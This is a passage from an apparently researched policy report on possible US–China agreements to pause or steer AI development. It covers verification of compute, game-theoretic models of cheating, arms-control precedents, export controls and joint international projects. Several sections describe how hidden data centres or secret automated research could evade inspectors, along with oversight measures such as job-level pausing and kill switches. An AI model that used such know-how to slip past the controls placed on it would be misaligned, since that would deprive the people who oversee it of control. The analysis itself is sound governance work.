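The fixed end date could also weaken the agreement. A state that cheats early in the pause risks losing several years of cooperation, but in the final months it has little left to lose, and a head start would be most valuable when everyone resumed. Tying the restart to safety evidence instead would reduce this problem, but the two governments might disagree about the evidence.

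A five-year pause would greatly reduce the danger from AI if safety research went well. In Gan's model, one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been, so five years at that rate would cut it to less than 1%. But the rate is an assumption, and the pause would achieve much less if researchers ran out of good ideas or could not study the problem without more capable models.

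The dates already look late. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's own forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. On that forecast, companies could hand over their research to AI before an agreement in 2029. The two governments would have to agree sooner, or their companies would have to slow down before there was an agreement. Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing (see "Verification and the time left to respond to cheating").

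### Where diplomacy stands

Diplomacy between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage than any of these plans. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two countries held talks on AI in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Xi's visit to Washington that week, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*).

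The summit nevertheless produced two results that both governments confirmed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not make clear which incidents they would report or what they would tell each other.

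US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the US and China would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with a later agreement because both governments could use them to check whether a model exceeded a limit.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions by itself and that humans should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump,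 calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention any agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

The two accounts don't contradict each other, since a government can leave a private understanding out of its announcement. But China has not publicly committed to the military rule, and neither side has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Similarly, in May the White House announced a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, but Chinese statements did not affirm it, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. An agreement to limit AI would need a single text that both governments sign.

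The Shenzhen understanding, even if it is firm, concerns the use of AI in war, so a laboratory could automate all its research without breaking it.

The two governments also seem to fear different things. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay did not mention extinction. A government with these worries might readily share information about AI hacking but see little reason to stop training more capable models. Reports through the incident channel could change its mind if they included convincing evidence that developers were losing control.

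On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN could give smaller countries a say and monitor an agreement, but it cannot force the United States or China to accept one. Neither country signed the Paris Call earlier that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

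### Whether export controls help or hinder

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips unresolved.

Export controls can make an agreement safer for the leader. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. To deter it from cheating, the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A shortage of chips in China also gives the United States bargaining power. For example, it could sell China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them.

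But the controls also give China reasons to refuse, because a freeze would keep it in second place. Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up.

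The export controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own supply. Inspectors can count chips more easily when nearly all of them come from a few factories whose governments cooperate. A separate Chinese industry would make inspectors more dependent on China's records.

For the next few years, the controls will probably do more to preserve the American lead than to undermine it, since Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They can help secure an agreement only if the United States is willing to trade them for something. If China expects the controls to remain whatever it does, they give it no reason to agree to inspections. The United States may be reluctant to relax them, since Bessent describes the American lead as the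 best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

### Whether restraint hands the lead to an authoritarian state

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. That state could use AI to watch its citizens and suppress dissent so effectively that nobody could ever remove its leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

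The risk that China would gain the lead is a strong objection to restraint by democracies alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The objection is weaker against an agreement that stops both countries, because China would then gain the lead only if it cheated.

An authoritarian state may find it easier to cheat. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers could expose a secret American project, while China could silence most of the people who might reveal a Chinese one. An agreement would therefore have to rely more on things inspectors can check for themselves, such as chips and electricity, than on leaks or official assurances.

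Scher and colleagues reply that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny than their treaty does. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. The treaty would give countries time to create safeguards first. They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to monitor computing and track researchers, so they propose keeping those powers narrow and their use transparent.

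Whether an agreement is better than racing depends on how much worse an authoritarian lead would be than a democratic one. Let a catastrophe be worth 0, a democratic lead 1, and an authoritarian lead some value *a* in between. Suppose racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, gives the democracies an 80% chance of leading. Suppose an agreement lowers the risk to 5%, but also lowers the democracies' chance to 60% because the other side might cheat. Racing is then worth 0.68 + 0.17*a*, and the agreement 0.57 + 0.38*a*. The agreement is better if *a* is above about 0.52.

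On these figures, someone who thinks an authoritarian lead would be nearly as bad as extinction should therefore race. But if better inspections kept the democracies' chance of leading at 75%, the agreement would be better than racing for any value of *a*. Much of the disagreement about authoritarian states is therefore about whether anyone could catch them cheating.

### Missiles and germs

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. They did not trust each other and allowed no inspections on their territory. Each used satellites to count the other's silos and missile submarines, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers. A joint commission dealt with suspected violations.

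Satellites could also catch cheating early. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke a treaty on missile defence signed on the same day as SALT I. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down before it came into use.

SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. AI developers might respond similarly to a limit on training, by improving their methods.

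The agreement also came after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. It allowed the Soviets about 1,600 land-based launchers and the Americans 1,054, partly because the Americans were ahead in bombers and warheads. China may likewise refuse a freeze while it is behind, unless it receives something in exchange.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of it operated under cover of civilian drug and vaccine research.

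In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections that could have exposed the Soviet programme or reassured the Soviets about American compliance.

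The two cases suggest that the four approaches will work only as well as each side can observe what matters.

| Approach | What a rival has to observe | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty: limits on training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Missiles for large sites, germs for what happens inside |
| Treaty: ban on research | What thousands of researchers are working on | Germs |
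| Threat of sabotage | How close a project is to a decisive advance | Germs |
| Leader promising restraint | What a future government will want | Neither, since nobody can inspect intentions |
| Pause and restart | Whether expert-level AI is secretly doing research | Germs, unless inspectors can see inside data centres |

A large data centre is as easy to see from space as a missile silo. But a silo has only one purpose, while a data centre can switch within a day from serving customers to training a forbidden model, much as a vaccine factory can make anthrax. Germ weapons work is easier to hide, however, because it can be done in a small laboratory, whereas the first developers to automate AI research will probably need many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.

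Governments can sometimes agree by limiting only what they can detect. In early 1963, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests alone. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, but both countries went on developing new weapons through underground tests for more than 25 years.

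## Verification and the time left to respond to cheating

Dewey says an outside observer might see no physical change during an intelligence explosion. That would make it hard to check that a rival is holding back. 33rd Square quotes him as saying an explosion could happen "at software speed, and in a self-contained way". A company could start one by giving its existing chips different work. Chan and colleagues also think outsiders could miss an explosion, because companies use their newest models internally first.

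Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into checking that known data centres are used as their owners declare and checking that nobody is hiding others. If a country breaks the agreement in secret, its rival has to find out while there is still time to respond.

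### What outsiders can find

New chips are the easiest thing to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, only three companies make the memory they need, and TSMC makes almost all the processors. Inspectors at these companies' plants could follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production. A secret factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build today.

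Finding the chips that companies already own is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is.

Satellites can help with large sites, which need distinctive cooling equipment.

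| Size in H100s | Power | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

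In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but they cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure depends heavily on that one test, and intelligence agencies may do better with their own satellites and spies.

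Satellites might miss a site with 10,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, these chips could perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft treaty allows for training a model, in about three days. In under ten months, they could perform 10^26, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Better training methods would also let cheaters use smaller sites each year.

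### Small experiments

Much research needs so few chips that no one could find them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better methods.

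Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret research group would eventually need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas were useful. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for large training runs and look for unfamiliar methods. A group could still make a discovery in secret, but using it in a monitored data centre would reveal it. The review would not catch a group with its own large hidden data centre.

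While people still do most of the research, governments can also watch the few who have the necessary skills. Making the research illegal would discourage many of them. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

This advantage disappears once AI can do the research itself. A hidden data centre could then run both the experiments and the AI systems conducting them, with very few people knowing about it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verification, especially if AI systems capable of doing the research exist before an agreement does.

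### Data centres with two uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a dilemma posed by almost any technology with both civilian and military uses. States want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. AI data centres pose a similar problem.

Inspectors may be able to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers by measuring how the chips use power and memory. Automated research is harder to recognise, because much of it consists of running finished models that write code and plan experiments. From the outside, this looks much like a bank using the same model to write its software. Telling them apart requires a person or an automated system to read what the model is writing, and a developer that is cheating could disguise that too.

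One way to check a known data centre without reading everything is to compare its declared work with its total computing:

1. The owner keeps a sealed record of every job the chips run.
2. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing the site did, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total.
3. Inspectors choose some jobs at random and run parts of them again on a small cluster that both sides trust.
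4. If the results differ, or the jobs do not account for the total, the inspectors investigate.

If 20 of 1,000 declared jobs are false, checking 50 at random gives about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 100 gives about 88%. The estimate of total computing also has to be precise. At a site the size of Colossus 2, a 5% error would equal nearly 60,000 H100s, enough to hide a large research project.

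### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. The table shows the main ones.

| Method | How it works | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report a violation or reveal it under questioning | Ready, but weak if only a few loyal people know |
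| Intelligence agencies | Spies, intercepted messages and financial records point to secret projects | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |
| Resident inspectors | Outsiders work full time inside a company | Ready; American nuclear power plants have had them since 1978 |
| Code review by AI | An AI reads a company's code and reports only violations | Similar tools exist, but inspectors need proof that the AI sees all the code |
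| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Some are common, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs much more development |
| Power sensors and repeated jobs | Inspectors use the four steps above | Needs much more development |

The methods that rely on people are therefore the most ready, but they will become less useful as AI replaces those people. The technical methods would last longer, but in June 2026 Scher still thought that checking how chips are used would require significant research first. Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, addresses how to record what goes into and out of a cluster when neither side trusts the other's chips.

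Governments could start with cruder methods. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to the chips until better technology is available. If inspectors could not tell what a monitored site was doing, they could have its power cut off. This would harm the site's customers, but it would work for any site the inspectors knew about.

### Why a state may refuse to prove that it is complying

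Inspectors can learn more than whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no amount of inspection does both, the states will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

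Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored those factories. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq blocked inspectors from entering Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and he had reason to, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. They cite research that found no evidence for the more familiar explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

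In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles after American negotiators found a less intrusive method. A sensor could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

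A rival can count large AI data centres without permission, as it could battleships, but what happens inside them is harder to check, as aircraft production was. An inspector might see a company's training methods, copy a model or learn which chips the military uses. The inspector's list of sites could also serve as a list of targets, which matters if states are threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

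AI inspectors would need an equivalent of the missile sensor, a device that reports only whether a job is forbidden. A neutral organisation could also do the inspecting and tell each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, which the international inspections in Iraq failed to do.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

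Discovering a violation may take months, even with good inspections. A country's response window is the time it has to act on a rival's secret advance before that advance becomes decisive. Gan models how long this window is and how it changes during a pause.

All the inputs are assumptions, including the cost of monitoring and how much each country values being in control, so the resulting dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

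A follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion:

Follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead and the follower advances 16.7 points a month, so the lead is six months. Of those 16.7 points, 3.4 come from the follower's own research and 13.3 from diffusion.

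If the leader now stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It would take only six if the follower kept up its speed, but it slows down because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Once the gap has halved, diffusion adds only about 6.6 points a month, and near the end the follower gains little more than the 3.4 points a month it makes on its own.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI. Diffusion then closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and the follower again catches up in 12 months.

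A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research (3.4 points a month in the example). But at that minimum speed, diffusion closes nearly all of the gap, so the leader would have almost no time to react if the follower secretly sped up.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan next asks whether two countries would choose to keep a pause. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances, and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

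| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time can restart its own programme, and the cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of discovery within the response window is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement. If the chance of discovery is any higher, cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement.

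A 32% chance of detecting a violation within a 12-month window requires enough monitoring to uncover an ongoing violation after 31 months on average. In Gan's example, this monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. Before that reduction, a pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so both accept the monitoring. They would refuse if it reduced their payoffs by more than 1.5.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping detection. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2, far more than the pause is worth to either country. Gan's agreement would therefore give poor protection against a reckless government.

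The threat to restart also has to be believable. It is in the example, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that discovered cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower, knowing this, would cheat. No amount of monitoring would help until month 6.1, when safety research would have made a race less deadly. The agreement could then work until month 10.4. A more dangerous race gives countries a stronger reason to make an agreement but can also make the punishment for breaking it less credible.

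Gan counts the resources used for monitoring but not the secrets it might expose. If each country considered the loss of secrets as bad as losing another 0.5, it would spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, so the agreement would need a response window of at least 10.3 months. In Gan's model, the window falls below that within six months of the start of the pause. A device that protected secrets could therefore extend the agreement by about a year, even if it were no better at detecting cheating.

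### How more compute shortens the response window

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research would go twice as fast after a year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause would therefore need less time to close the same gap.

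| Months into the pause | Time to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later, it would be too slow, because by then the follower could catch up in 8.61 months. The inspectors have to detect violations faster as the pause goes on to deter cheating as well as they did at the start.

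The agreement is worthwhile only while its value is at least 1.0, the value of a race. It falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause, when the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would lose more by doing so than they gained from the pause. Plan A's pause would have to last five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

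Gan makes the strong assumption that the follower's advance is decisive once it overtakes the paused leader. In the same model, if a follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends after 36 months, the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it restarts with far more compute and soon overtakes the follower again. The time left to respond matters most if the follower could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

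### What would make the agreement last longer

The date is sensitive to the inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never is |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
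| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never is |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to catch up before the pause ended, so this version of the game no longer applies.

Being prepared to restart quickly is also valuable. If the leader needs two months to restart after it discovers cheating, the agreement loses eight months. A paused company would therefore have to keep its research staff and equipment ready, which might make its rival suspect that it was planning to cheat.

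Shared safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's example, the follower matches the leader's safety work and inspectors check that it does. This cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries are then willing to pay for more monitoring, and each has less to gain by cheating. The agreement lasts until month 25.5 even though the follower can still catch up just as quickly.

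When the follower has as much compute as the leader, it relies on its own research instead of diffusion, so it does not slow down as it gets closer. It catches up in 4.4 months, less than the 6.89 months the agreement requires, so the agreement fails from the start. Halving the monitoring cost reduces the requirement to 3.45 months, and the agreement could then begin. A low monitoring cost may therefore be essential to an agreement between near equals.

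Selling China chips would make the agreement easier to sign. But unless the United States got much better inspections in return, the sales would also make the agreement harder to keep, because the United States would have less time to respond to cheating.

### What happens when the pause ends

The compute overhang objection is that progress would leap forward once a pause ended, and Gan's model suggests that the leap could be very large. If compute doubles every six months during a three-year pause, there is 64 times as much at the end, and research goes eight times as fast. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. After the pause, it takes 3.6 months, so a three-month safety test would finish when the process was nearly over.

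Even so, the pause greatly reduces the danger in Gan's model, because researchers use the time to make AI safer. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 7% with a two-year pause and 2.3% with a three-year pause. These figures assume that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it cannot, the chance is 99% after a race and still 79% after a two-year pause.

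Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a single developer can sometimes reduce the risk by pausing, even if it learns nothing in the meantime. When it resumes with more chips, it spends less time at each dangerous stage. This works if the pause starts before about month 12.8 of the 18-month process. A later pause that taught researchers nothing would add to the risk, because the developer would be holding a more dangerous model while it waited.

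Both results assume that an advance of a given size is equally dangerous whether it happens quickly or slowly, which means that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ equals 1 (see "How risk adds up across many developers"). If ζ were 2, going five times as fast would make the same advance roughly five times as dangerous. Safety research during the pause would have to remove more than 80% of the danger just to make up for the leap. Three years of research would remove about 95% at the rate Gan assumes, but only about 79% at half that rate, in which case the pause would achieve almost nothing.

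The overhang objection is therefore strong against a pause that only stops development, but much weaker against one in which safety research goes well. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic, so relying on safety research alone would be risky.

### Limiting new chips as well

Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting the growth of compute during the pause. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cap on how many AI chips companies may make each year, and a reserve in which a government buys most or all of the best chips and controls their release.

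In Gan's model, a limit on chips would also preserve the time left to respond to cheating. If neither country added compute during the pause, the follower would always need more than 12 months to catch up, and the agreement would not expire. If a partial limit slowed compute growth from two doublings a year to one, the follower would take about 38 months to accumulate the chips it would otherwise have by month 18.9, so the agreement would remain worthwhile for the whole three-year pause.

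One advantage of a chip limit is that new chips are the easiest thing for inspectors to track. But Sastry and colleagues warn that it would raise the price of computing, which would hurt people who already struggle to afford it. Chipmakers would lose sales, and companies would be able to serve fewer customers with the AI that the agreement still allowed.

Better software would gradually undermine the limit. Even under a complete freeze on new chips, efficiency gains at the rate Li's figures imply would increase the follower's effective computing power nearly 1.8-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's example. The response window would still shrink, though less than half as fast. A lasting agreement would also need to slow software research, and small software experiments are among the hardest things to detect.

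## Steering an intelligence explosion that is not prevented

The forecasters behind Plan A do not think people can prevent superintelligence, but they hope to slow it down until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even in their slower scenario, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

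Steering an intelligence explosion means changing the order in which it produces new capabilities, the conditions under which it happens, or who benefits from it, without stopping it. Some forms of steering slow the explosion for a while, and they differ in how much cooperation they need.

| Form of steering | What it changes | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a lead on safety work | Conditions | The leading companies in one country |
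| Building defences first | Order | Nobody, unless it includes holding back dangerous capabilities |
| Overseeing automated research | Conditions | One government and its companies |
| A joint project | Conditions and beneficiaries | Several governments |
| Sharing power and benefits | Beneficiaries | The main rivals, before one of them wins |

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can pause to work on safety and still finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of this idea. In 2024 he urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because it could later "cash in" some of its lead to make AI safe.

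The best time for the leading AI company to pause is probably during the intelligence explosion. If AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, a two-month pause delays as much progress as a 20-month pause would today. But the company can pause only until its closest rival catches up. A company that is eight months ahead of China and one month ahead of another American company can pause for only a month, unless the other American company pauses too.

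A leading country can also slow down without stopping. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that companies not pool their chips once an explosion has begun. Pooling them would quickly triple the compute available for the largest training runs.

Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, then accept American safety rules or be too weak to refuse them. The US government would also have to be willing to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its aim.

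### Building defences first

AI may speed up attacks more than defences. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly with software, defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Governments therefore gain most by starting early on defences that take a long time to build, such as medical countermeasures.

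Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes changing the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Only an international project would be allowed to carry out very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at developing other potentially catastrophic technologies, but companies could still build other advanced AI. Governments would speed up AI that helps people make decisions, such as systems for forecasting or for finding mutually beneficial agreements, by offering grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments. A country might benefit if its rival had these systems too.

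Forethought expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from permitted AI and would face severe penalties. But permitted and forbidden AI are hard to separate, because a model that writes good software already has many of the skills that AI research needs (see "Why many lines of AI development lead to the same capability"). Forethought also acknowledges that a customer might be able to train a permitted model further until it had forbidden capabilities.

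Even without an agreement, a country can pay for defences and share its safety research. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

Shared safety research reverses the unilateralist's curse, because a single success can help everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of finding a reliable way to control superintelligence, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. The others still have to use the method, and they may not if it slows them down.

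### Overseeing automated research

Chan and colleagues recommend more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and ways to pause particular jobs. An official could then stop the AI systems designing a new model without interrupting the data centre's service to hospitals and banks. Officials would probably be more willing to do this than to cut off power to the whole site.

A government can impose such oversight on its own companies without a treaty, but it needs their records to know which jobs are research. It also has to act quickly, though the waiting period between models that Amodei proposes would give officials more time to decide.

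Governments may also fail to act because each advance seems modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Officials could prepare emergency plans now and carry them out when AI reaches that point.

### A joint project

Several governments could replace competing developers with one project under their joint control. This would be a form of international coordination, one of Dewey's four strategies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies begin with a pilot project, expand it, absorb the remaining projects and then make agreements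 with adversaries.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

- **Members.** The nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.
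- **Votes.** The United States has 52%. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- **Physical control.** Half the data centres are in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches. If it is technically feasible, each founder also holds part of the encrypted model, and nobody can unlock it unless two-thirds of them agree.
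- **Outsiders.** Countries that stop training frontier models receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its ownership, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The United States could make most decisions alone and block any major one. To make a major decision, it would need support from at least five of the other eight founders.

Countries that pooled their resources in a joint AI project might gain a large enough lead to pause for months at dangerous stages. But Forethought warns that such a project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and that its secrets might be harder to keep. The project would also still have a rival if China stayed out.

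Negotiations could also take too long. Intelsat's members began with interim terms, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought would copy this approach so that the project could start quickly. Its interim terms would end no later than five years after the project developed AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

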